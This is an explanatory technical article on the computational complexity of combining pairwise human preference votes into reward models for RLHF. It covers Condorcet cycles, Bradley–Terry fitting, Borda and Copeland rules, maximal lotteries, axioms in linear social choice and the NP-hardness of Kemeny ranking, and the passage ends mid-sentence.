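# The computational complexity of aggregating pairwise human preferences into reward models

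## What does it mean to combine pairwise preferences into a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers of AI language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements of a language model's answers, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward. Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a person called an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and says which is better.

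Annotators disagree, so fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons is a kind of voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats it this way, drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. The theory offers many ways to combine votes, and they differ greatly in how much computation they need. Some remain fast with thousands of responses, while for others every known exact algorithm becomes impractically slow on some inputs once there are more than a few dozen responses. The computational complexity of preference aggregation is the study of which methods can be computed quickly and which cannot. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single reward with a weighted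 set of rewards that mirrors the annotators' disagreement, and proves that finding a perfect set is NP-hard, a term that the last part of this section explains.

### From votes to preference fractions

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a typical dataset of 40,476 comparisons. For each prompt, they took two responses, each from a different language model, and asked three to five annotators to compare them on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Annotators could also reject both responses.

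The preference fraction $p_{ij}$ is the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. If three of four annotators choose $i$, then $p_{ij}$ is 3/4. Since $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$, one number per pair is enough. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies this method to several public datasets and drops the pairs on which annotators split evenly.

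A handful of annotators gives only an estimate of what a larger population thinks. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of annotators, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains. With four annotators the estimate is rough, since an evenly divided population produces a three-to-one vote, one way or the other, half of the time. The 2025 hardness proof assumes the fractions are known exactly, so the difficulty it establishes would remain even with unlimited data.

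Developers commonly discard the vote fractions before training and keep only the majority's choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, after setting aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Carelessness explains little of this, since more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and a sensible person could prefer either the 356-word response, which went through various considerations, or the 53-word one.

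Wang and colleagues filter more strictly. For each pair, they keep the three votes that are closest together, and they remove the pair if those three still differ by more than two points on the scale, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is reasonable for giving one reward model a clear target, but it removes the evidence needed to study how people disagree.

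### Why majorities can go round in a circle

A reward function gives each response to a prompt a number, and numbers come in order. If $r(a) > r(b)$ and $r(b) > r(c)$, then $r(a) > r(c)$. So a reward function always yields a consistent ranking (ties aside, which the theory usually assumes away). Majority opinion carries no such guarantee, and three annotators with three responses are enough to show it:

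| | Ranking, best first | Prefers a to b | Prefers b to c | Prefers c to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| Annotator 2 | b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| Annotator 3 | c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| Preference fraction | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each annotator is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) derives the same cycle by writing each ranking as a table of wins (+1) and losses (−1) and averaging the three tables, which gives a net margin of 1/3 for each of these majority preferences.

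No reward function can match all three majorities, because whichever response it scores highest, two thirds of the annotators prefer one of the others to it. The ranking a, b, c matches two of the three majorities, which is the most any ranking can match.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in general that, if no pair is tied, a reward function that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a function for the reason just given. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and each response's reward can be the number of other responses it beats. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking the responses three at a time is enough to detect any cycle.

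How often cycles occur among real annotators is much less clear. For three responses, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of annotators with each of the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. If each annotator's ranking is instead uniformly random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They prove the same under the Luce model, which allows some responses to be more popular than others within fixed limits. But these results assume particular distributions of rankings, and people who share a language and some common sense may agree far more than those assumptions allow. A dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference can't show how often cycles occur either, because it has only two responses per prompt and a cycle requires at least three.

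### How developers fit a standard reward model

The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that the preference fraction depends only on the difference between two reward values, through the logistic function:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal rewards give a fraction of 1/2. A gap of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives 2/3, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 9/10. To fit the model, developers look for the reward function that makes the recorded votes most probable, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss

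$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))}\right).$$

A comparison adds little to this sum if the winner's reward is far above the loser's, and a lot if it is far below. The reward function is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss. Because the same parameters score every prompt and response, the reward model can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

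The model cannot fit the three-annotator example exactly. To match the 2/3 of annotators who prefer a to b, the reward for a must be 0.69 higher than the reward for b. The same fraction prefer b to c, so b must be 0.69 above c. That puts a about 1.39 above c, which corresponds to 4/5 of annotators preferring a to c, but only 1/3 do. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, because each wins as many votes as it loses, and the fitted model then predicts an even split on every pair.

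If the preferences contain no cycle, a single Bradley–Terry reward model can in principle represent disagreement through the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. In practice it seems to do this badly. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on majority labels and on all individual votes, then tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. The models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even after training on all the votes.

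The next stage of training magnifies any gap between rewards. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues' survey describes, the trained language model produces each response with its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by about 0.69, a $\beta$ of 10 makes the odds 1,024 to 1. When the model gives one of these two responses, it now gives the one that two thirds of annotators preferred 99.9% of the time.

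### One reward, a mixture, or a policy

Aggregation can produce a single reward function, which requires resolving every disagreement among annotators. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model resolves these disagreements by minimizing the logistic loss. Another method chooses the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators. The two methods can require very different amounts of computation.

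A mixture, which is a set of reward functions with non-negative weights that sum to 1, preserves the disagreements among annotators. For the three annotators, the mixture can contain three reward functions, each with weight 1/3. The first gives a, b and c the values 3, 2 and 1, the second gives those values to b, c and a, and the third gives them to c, a and b. The reward functions that place a above b then have a total weight of 2/3, as do those that place b above c and those that place c above a. These weights match the fraction of annotators with each preference, although no single reward function could match even the three majorities. Halpern and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, call a mixture an "ensemble" and call this property "pairwise calibration", which means that for every pair, the total weight of the reward functions that favor each option equals the share of annotators who prefer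 it. A developer can train one language model per reward function, and then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

Different populations can produce the same pairwise votes, so the reward functions in a mixture should not be read as descriptions of actual groups. If half the annotators rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a, the vote on every pair is split 1/2 to 1/2. The split is the same if all six rankings are equally common. Since pairwise votes cannot distinguish these two populations, they can only be used to find some mixture that fits.

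In other applications the reward functions are already known, perhaps one for each objective or group of users, and the task is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each response the language model could give to a prompt. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe methods that maximise the reward for the worst-served objective or some other non-linear average of the rewards. They also describe methods that produce a small portfolio of policies, so that for each average in a wide range, at least one policy is nearly optimal.

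Unlike votes, the input to this problem includes how strongly people feel. The 2026 survey gives an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal. For two people, one from each half, the product of the values is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so a rule that maximises the product picks the first, which everyone values moderately. A vote between the two would split evenly and would not show this difference in how the values are distributed.

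### What makes a problem hard

Complexity theory measures running time against input size, the number of bits needed to write the problem down. For $m$ responses to one prompt, the input consists of $m(m-1)/2$ preference fractions, each written as a pair of whole numbers in binary. Three responses give 3 fractions and twenty give 190. The number of possible rankings grows much faster, from 6 for three responses to about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for twenty. Trying every ranking is therefore impractical for twenty responses, even though the 190 fractions would fit on a page.

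An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size. For example, an algorithm that looks for a Condorcet cycle by checking every set of three responses runs in polynomial time. With twenty responses, it has 1,140 sets to check. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer, including whether a Condorcet cycle exists.

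NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. If each majority contest is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, one such question is whether the responses can be ordered so that at most $k$ arrows point backwards. Finding such an order may take a long search, but counting the backward arrows in a given order is quick. For directed graphs in general, this question is the yes-or-no form of the minimum feedback arc set problem. Every question in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer in polynomial time doesn't need the evidence. The hardness results in this field depend on the standard conjecture that some questions in NP are not in P, written P ≠ NP.

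A reduction from problem A to problem B uses a method for B to solve A. If a fast method for B would then give a fast method for A, B is at least as hard as A, up to a polynomial factor. B is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. NP-completeness applies only to yes-or-no questions, while NP-hardness also applies to tasks such as "find a mixture". To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it. Minimum feedback arc set is a common choice.

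Some reductions use B as an oracle, a subroutine that we assume answers one kind of question correctly and whose calls we count. In their proof, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues build a polynomial-time algorithm for minimum feedback arc set from an oracle that determines whether some mixture reproduces a given set of fractions.

All of this concerns exact solutions, and a problem that is hard to solve exactly may be easy to solve approximately. When every pair of responses has a majority winner, ranking the responses by the number of contests lost, fewest first, takes on the order of $m^2$ steps and gives at most five times the smallest possible number of backward arrows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses this guarantee in fitting rewards. For mixtures, the natural approximation allows a small average error in the fractions.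 Whether a good approximate mixture exists is a separate question from whether an algorithm can find it quickly.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find an optimal ranking in polynomial time on every input, but one could still be exact and fast on every dataset anyone has collected. If the majorities contain no cycle, ranking the responses by the number of contests they win agrees with every majority, so no further search is needed. With eight responses, a computer can try all 40,320 rankings.

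Perfect calibration is easier in the many real datasets where each prompt has just two responses, provided the reward functions may take any form. Each reward function can be built by drawing a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and placing $i$ above $j$ whenever $p_{ij}$ exceeds $t$. For every pair, a share $p_{ij}$ of thresholds places $i$ above $j$. The reward function changes only when $t$ passes one of the observed fractions, so a mixture with one more reward function than there are pairs is enough for perfect calibration. The difficulty in the 2025 theorem therefore comes from comparing many responses to the same prompt with one another, since each reward function must rank them consistently, rather than from the number of prompts alone.

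We also can't assume that hard inputs are rare, because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how common they are. Finding out takes either experiments or a theorem about a narrower class of inputs. The experiments so far are encouraging but modest. On four public datasets, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues used a heuristic, a method without a guarantee, to build mixtures of two to four reward functions. These mixtures matched the vote fractions more closely than any single ranking could, though not perfectly.

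## Which aggregation rules can be computed efficiently?

Several well-known rules for combining comparisons run in polynomial time, including the one that developers already use. They differ in what they return and in whose preferences they can override. A small profile, meaning a list of everyone's rankings, makes the differences visible. Seven annotators rank four responses to one prompt:

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best first |
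|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, d, c |
| 2 | b, c, d, a |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |

Five of the seven prefer a to b, five prefer b to c, and four prefer c to a, so the majorities form a Condorcet cycle. Each of these three responses also beats d: a by five votes to two, b by seven to none, and c by four to three. Four rules turn these votes into the following numbers:

| Response | Borda score (votes won) | Bradley–Terry reward | Copeland score (majorities won) | Maximal lottery (probability) |
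|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 1.28 | 2 | 3/7 |
| b | 14 | 1.44 | 2 | 1/7 |
| c | 10 | 0.82 | 2 | 3/7 |
| d | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Bradley–Terry fitting and the Borda score

A response's Borda score is the number of votes it wins across all its pairwise contests. Dividing this score by the number of annotators gives the sum of the response's preference fractions, $\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$. Computing every score takes about $m^2$ additions for $m$ responses, and sorting the scores gives the ranking.

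Fitting a Bradley–Terry model takes more work, but it is still tractable when each response has its own free reward or when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. In both cases, the logistic loss is convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is global, and standard methods can approximate the minimum to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Freezing a language model and training only its last layer is an example of the linear case. Training the whole network makes the problem non-convex, so this guarantee no longer applies.

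The two rules are closely related. Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often and that each response has its own free reward. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each $r_i$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the Borda score that the fitted model predicts, and the right side is the actual Borda score, written as a sum of fractions. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted score, so the rewards must put the responses in Borda order. In the table, both rules rank b first, then a, c and d. But the fitted rewards imply that 46% of annotators prefer a to b, when 71% actually do.

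Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell established this link for reward models. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In this version, some responses can appear in the data more often than others, and a response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn from the same source as the data. The ranking therefore depends on how the developer sampled the responses, even with unlimited votes.

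In the seven-annotator profile, a moves from second to first, with eight votes to b's seven, if we remove d, which loses to every other alternative. It also comes first if d stays but appears less than half as often as each of the others. No annotator's opinion changes in either case. The alternatives in a real dataset usually come from particular language models, so what those models tend to generate affects which response gets the highest reward.

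Shirali and colleagues also show that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the average of the annotators' reward functions. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to a mixed population is therefore not an average of its members' reward functions.

Borda scores do have a strong statistical case behind them. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how many noisy comparisons it takes to find the top $k$ of $m$ items. (They call their method Copeland counting, but it counts single comparisons won, which makes it a Borda score.) They divide each item's expected score by $m$. If the gap between the $k$-th and the next item is at least

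$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{m\,\bar{n}}},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of comparisons per pair, then counting wins finds the right set except with probability at most $1/m^{14}$. This requires no assumption about the preference fractions, Bradley–Terry or otherwise. With 1/7 in place of the 8, they prove that some inputs make every possible method fail at least one time in seven. Counting is thus optimal up to a constant, though the constant is generous: the two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which corresponds to about 3,100 times as many comparisons.

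### Copeland scores

Borda scoring can fail to select a response that beats every other by majority vote. If three annotators rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, then a beats both b and c by three votes to two, but b has a Borda score of seven pairwise votes and a has six.

The Copeland score avoids this by counting majorities instead of votes. A response's score is the number of other responses $j$ for which $p_{ij} > 1/2$, so a response that beats all the others always comes first. Computing the ranking requires checking each pair once and sorting the scores.

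The rule ignores the size of each majority. In the seven-annotator profile, b's seven-to-none win over d counts as much as c's four-to-three win over a. The three responses in the cycle have two wins each, so another rule has to break the tie.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the responses that no single response beats on average. It gives response $i$ a probability $w_i$ such that

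$$w_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \qquad \sum_i w_i\, p_{ij} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for every response } j,$$

with $p_{jj}$ set to 1/2. In words, draw a response from the lottery and a random annotator will like it at least as well as $j$, at least half of the time, whichever $j$ is the rival. These conditions form a linear program, a problem in which all constraints are linear inequalities, and polynomial-time algorithms solve linear programs. A solution always exists, because the conditions describe optimal play in a symmetric two-player game in which each player names a response and the annotators decide who wins.

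The solution for a cycle of three is easy to find by hand, because each response gets a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In the seven-annotator profile, b beats c by three votes, c beats a by one, and a beats b by three, so a, b and c get probabilities of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. A response drawn from this lottery wins exactly half the time against each of a, b and c, and about 69% of the time against d. Removing d changes the Borda ranking but not the lottery.

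These probabilities would make poor rewards. Response c is three times as likely as b, although five of the seven annotators prefer b to c. The lottery balances the responses against one another, and its weights don't indicate how a response would fare in a different set. The lottery is better understood as a policy for the language model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that the maximal lottery is the target of Nash learning from human feedback, a training method built on such a game between policies.

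### Rewards that depend on features

Borda and Copeland rank the responses that annotators have compared. A reward model must also score new responses, so it has to compute each score from the response's features, which restricts the rankings it can produce. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model of this situation called linear social choice.

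Each response $i$ has a known vector $\phi_i$ of $k$ numbers, which might be a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. A reward function is a vector $\theta$ of the same length, and the reward is the inner product $r(i) = \theta \cdot \phi_i$. Each annotator ranks the responses according to their own private $\theta$. The aggregation rule takes the rankings as input and must output a single $\theta$.

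A ranking is feasible if some $\theta$ produces it without ties, and many rankings are infeasible. Nasipuri and colleagues give the simplest example, which has three responses with a single feature whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive $\theta$ ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative $\theta$ ranks them 0, 1, 2, so no feasible ranking puts the middle response first. With $m$ responses and $k$ features, at most $m^{O(k)}$ rankings are feasible, far fewer than the $m!$ possible rankings when $m$ is much larger than $k$.

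However, we can efficiently check whether a set of required preferences is feasible by using a linear program to search for a $\theta$ with $r(i) \geq r(j) + 1$ for every required preference of $i$ over $j$. Requiring a gap of 1 rather than any positive gap doesn't rule out any feasible set, because multiplying $\theta$ by a large enough number makes every positive gap at least 1.

Ge and colleagues ask whether aggregation rules satisfy two axioms, or properties that a reasonable rule should have. Pareto optimality requires the output to rank $i$ above $j$ if every annotator prefers $i$ to $j$. Pairwise majority consistency requires the output to be the feasible ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. When rankings are unrestricted, Copeland satisfies both axioms and Borda satisfies Pareto optimality.

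### How a convex loss overrules a unanimous preference

In the linear model, Bradley–Terry fitting violates both axioms. Ge and colleagues use a counterexample with only two features to prove this for a family of rules that minimise a convex loss on the comparisons, including the hinge and exponential losses.

Three responses have feature vectors x = (2, 1), y = (1, 1) and z = (0, 0). Two thirds of annotators rank them x, y, z, and the rest rank them z, y, x. A linear reward always gives z a value of 0, but it can give x and y any values because their vectors are linearly independent. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives x, y and z evenly spaced rewards of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The only parameter vector $\theta$ that produces these rewards is about (0.47, 0), so the fitted reward does not depend on the second feature.

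Suppose each response also has a near-copy. The copies of x and y lie a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ to the left of the originals. The copy of z, called z′, lies at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, slightly to the left and slightly up, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Annotators in the minority, with $\theta = (-1, 0)$, prefer z′ to z because it is further left. Annotators in the majority prefer it because it is higher, provided they care enough about the second feature. Everyone then prefers z′ to z. But the copies barely change the loss, so the fitted $\theta$ stays close to (0.47, 0), and z′ gets a lower reward than z. The same example violates pairwise majority consistency, because two thirds of annotators share one feasible ranking and the output differs from it.

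Nasipuri and colleagues note a small error in the published proof. The proof gives the majority's vector as (1, 1), which would place z′ below z. Any vector $(1, t)$ with $t$ greater than $1/\delta$ corrects this, so the theorem still holds.

The problem arises because the loss depends on the size of reward gaps. Since z and z′ are almost identical, ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss. Correcting the order would require giving the second feature more than $1/\delta$ times the weight of the first, which would worsen the fit on the long, contested comparisons. Scaling $\theta$ up until the small gap matters doesn't work either, because annotators disagree on the comparisons with large gaps, so enlarging those gaps incurs a heavy penalty from one side or the other. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the result as a finite "budget" for the length of $\theta$, which long and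 common comparisons mostly use up.

Ge and colleagues show that fitting only the majority's choice on each pair, as many developers already do, restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No rule that depends only on the winner of each majority contest can satisfy Pareto optimality in the linear model.

The proof uses nine responses with four features each. Eight of them lie at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and the ninth lies at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The ninth wins every majority contest, but no linear reward can rank it first, because its reward is always smaller than the largest absolute value of any entry of $\theta$, and one of the eight earns that value. The output must therefore place at least one of the eight above the ninth. For each of the eight, there are five annotators whose rankings produce the same majority results and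 who all prefer the ninth response to it. So a rule that uses only majority results will reverse a unanimous preference for some set of annotators.

### Filling the ranking one position at a time

Both axioms are still achievable in polynomial time. Ge and colleagues construct a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, or LCPO, which works as follows:

1. Compute every response's Copeland score, and list the pairs on which all annotators agree.
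2. For the top position, test the responses in order of Copeland score. A linear program checks whether some $\theta$ ranks the response first while respecting every unanimous preference. The first response to pass takes the position.
3. Fix that choice, and fill the second position in the same way, then the third, and so on to the end.

The process always produces a ranking, because each annotator's own ranking is feasible by assumption and respects all unanimous preferences. If the Copeland ranking is feasible, LCPO returns it, so LCPO satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first whenever more than half of the annotators do, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

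The number of linear programs is on the order of $m^2$, where $m$ is the number of responses. It is at most 210 for 20 responses, which is trivial, but could reach two million for 2,000 responses.

LCPO needs only the direction of each majority and the list of unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate by sampling without collecting full rankings. However, it can give two groups of annotators the same ranking separately but a different one when they are pooled. It also selects only a ranking, so any $\theta$ that produces this ranking will do, and the sizes of the reward gaps don't reflect how many people agreed. Those sizes affect reinforcement learning, as the effect of $\beta$ showed earlier, so someone would still have to choose them on other grounds. An alternative is to choose the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements. This rule treats pooled groups consistently, but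 it violates Pareto optimality, and the underlying Kemeny problem is NP-hard.

### Richer rewards or better data

The failures come from a reward class that is too rigid, but a richer class does not necessarily prevent them. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear and let the fitted reward be any polynomial of degree at most $q$. They show that for every fixed $q$, Bradley–Terry fitting still fails both axioms, with two features and three annotators.

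Two of the annotators care only about the first feature, $x$, and one cares only about the second, $y$. The construction uses $q(q+1) + 2$ responses, and the annotators disagree about every pair except one. In that pair, one response is at the origin and the other, which everyone prefers, is slightly higher on both features. Hollender and Kraiczy place the remaining responses so that the reward $-x - y$ gives the best possible loss when the two responses in the agreed pair coincide. They put $q + 1$ of these responses on each of $q$ parallel lines, so no other polynomial of degree $q$ fits equally well. Separating the agreed pair very slightly barely moves the optimum, so the optimal reward still falls in the direction that everyone likes and reverses the unanimous preference.

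They prove a similar result for Pareto optimality with neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Both theorems fix the degree or width first, then construct a set of responses for which it is too small. A polynomial of higher degree could fit that set, and if each response can be assigned its own reward independently, the Borda link guarantees Pareto optimality. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that depends on capacity alone and holds for any number of responses, but they don't show that large reward models often violate Pareto optimality.

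Changing the data works better. In the linear model, an annotator's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between the responses' feature vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an idealised dataset in which these differences all have the same length and cover all directions evenly. Bradley–Terry fitting on this dataset satisfies Pareto optimality, even for directions in which no comparison was made, provided at least two annotators have different directions.

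With such even data, each annotator's part of the loss falls as $\theta$ turns towards that annotator's vector, if $\theta$ keeps the same length. If a fitted $\theta$ went against a direction that every annotator likes, turning it towards that direction would bring it closer to every annotator's vector and lower every part of the loss. The original $\theta$ therefore could not have been the minimum.

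If the lengths of the differences vary with direction, Pareto optimality can fail even when the directions are uniform. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference. Covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and in a space of several hundred dimensions it could take a great many comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many are needed.

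Pairwise majority consistency fails even on the idealised data, but this is probably not a real loss. With two types of annotator, the axiom would force the reward to jump from one type's vector to the other's as the first type's share passes one half, whereas an intermediate vector would suit many applications better.

### Linear programs with slack

LCPO depends on the assumption that each annotator's ranking is feasible. If no $\theta$ respects all the unanimous preferences, it can't fill even the first position. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption and let the reward depart from linearity by a separate amount for each response:

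$$r(i) = \theta \cdot \phi_i + s_i.$$

The number $s_i$ is called slack. For the three responses at 0, 1 and 2, setting $\theta = 1$ and giving the middle one a slack of 1.001 is enough to rank it first. Enough slack can produce any ranking, so the aim is to use as little as possible. This is a single linear program:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |s_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \cdot (\phi_i - \phi_j) + s_i - s_j \geq \eta \ \text{ for every } (i,j) \in P,$$

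with each entry of $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The constant $\eta$ is the smallest reward gap that counts as a preference, and $P$ is the set of majority preferences to enforce. The limits on $\theta$ stop the program from stretching the linear part until the slack becomes negligible.

If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method must remove some of them. It sorts the responses by number of contests lost, fewest first, which is the approximation for minimum feedback arc set described earlier. It then removes every majority preference for a lower-ranked response over a higher-ranked one. In the seven-annotator profile, a, b and c each lose one contest. If ties are broken alphabetically, the order is a, b, c, d, and the method removes only the four-to-three preference for c over a.

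This procedure never removes a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone prefers $i$ to $j$. Each annotator who puts a response above $i$ also puts it above $j$, so any response that beats $i$ also beats $j$. This means $j$ has every loss that $i$ has, plus a loss to $i$, so $i$ always comes earlier in the order. The reward with slack therefore satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on every profile. It also ranks a response first if that response beats all the others.

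The total slack is at most $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, because we can set $\theta$ to zero and space the slacks $\eta$ apart along any ranking that satisfies $P$. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct profiles that force at least half this amount. If $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$, the total stays below a constant, largely because a smaller required gap needs less slack. A positive total doesn't prove that no linear reward can satisfy the preferences, since the chosen $\eta$ may exceed the largest gap that a $\theta$ within the limits can achieve on every pair.

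The larger practical problem is that slack exists only for responses in the data. A new response has features but no $s_i$, so it can be scored only with $\theta$, and the $\theta$ that needs the least slack may rank badly by itself. In one example, four responses have a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The program with $\eta = 1$ returns a slightly negative $\theta$, which reverses four of the six pairwise preferences. A positive $\theta$ would reverse only two but require more slack.

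Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the objective. For each pair in $P$, they measure how far the linear part alone falls short of the gap $\eta$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these shortfalls. This keeps the problem a linear program. Counting the reversed pairs directly would require variables restricted to 0 and 1, making it an integer program with no known efficient method. In the example, setting $\lambda = 30$ makes $\theta$ positive and raises the total slack from 3.03 to 4.95. However large $\lambda$ becomes, the slack stays below $(\eta + \Delta\sqrt{k})\lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, where $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between the feature vectors of any pair in $P$.

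They tested both programs on the Machine Deliberation dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic of debate. A sample of 500 topics gave 2,000 statements, each with 768 features from a standard text-embedding model. The percentages show how many preferences in $P$ each method's $\theta$ reversed, with the slack removed:

| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed | Running time |
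|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 309 s |
| Least slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 2,979 s |

Nasipuri and colleagues report the improvement over Bradley–Terry as 16.12%. This is a difference in percentage points, from 17.51 to 1.39, which removes about nine tenths of the reversals. The total slack was small, about 0.002 with $\eta$ at 0.00001, but slack alone, with $\theta$ at zero, would have needed at most 0.02, because the constraints connect only statements on the same topic. The linear part accounts for most of the ranking, but not all of it.

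The comparison somewhat favors the new programs because it counts reversals among the same preferences that they take as constraints. It therefore measures fit to the training data, not accuracy on new statements. Bradley–Terry fitting also has a different objective, since it aims to match every vote, including the minority's. That objective less easily explains why it reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences, and these reversals show that the failure described in the theory can occur with real annotators.

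The penalty reduces such reversals but can't always prevent them. The set $P$ depends only on which response won each majority contest, so the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues still applies to $\theta$ without its slack. On some profiles, $\theta$ must therefore reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

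## Why is it hard to find the ranking that disagrees least with the annotators?

The most direct way to fit a ranking to people's comparisons is to minimise disagreements, which are pairs of responses that the ranking and an annotator put in opposite orders. The ranking with the fewest disagreements, summed over all annotators, is called the Kemeny ranking, after the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959. A reward function that follows this ranking minimises the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for each comparison that the reward gets wrong and 0 otherwise. Bradley–Terry fitting instead minimises the logistic loss on the same comparisons.

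If a response beats every other by majority vote, the Kemeny ranking always puts it first, but Borda scoring may not. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* that the Kemeny ranking is also the most likely to be correct under a model that goes back to Condorcet, in which the annotators' rankings are noisy copies of one true ranking. This statistical argument is weaker when people disagree because their tastes differ.

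### Counting disagreements as backward arrows

The seven annotators of the previous section split as follows on their four responses:

| Majority preference | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 5 to 2 | 3 |
| b over c | 5 to 2 | 3 |
| c over a | 4 to 3 | 1 |
| a over d | 5 to 2 | 3 |
| b over d | 7 to 0 | 7 |
| c over d | 4 to 3 | 1 |

A ranking that sided with the majority on every pair would still disagree with the minorities, at a cost of 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 12. Reversing a majority preference adds its margin, because the ranking then disagrees with the larger group instead of the smaller one. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $i$ to $j$, every ranking satisfies

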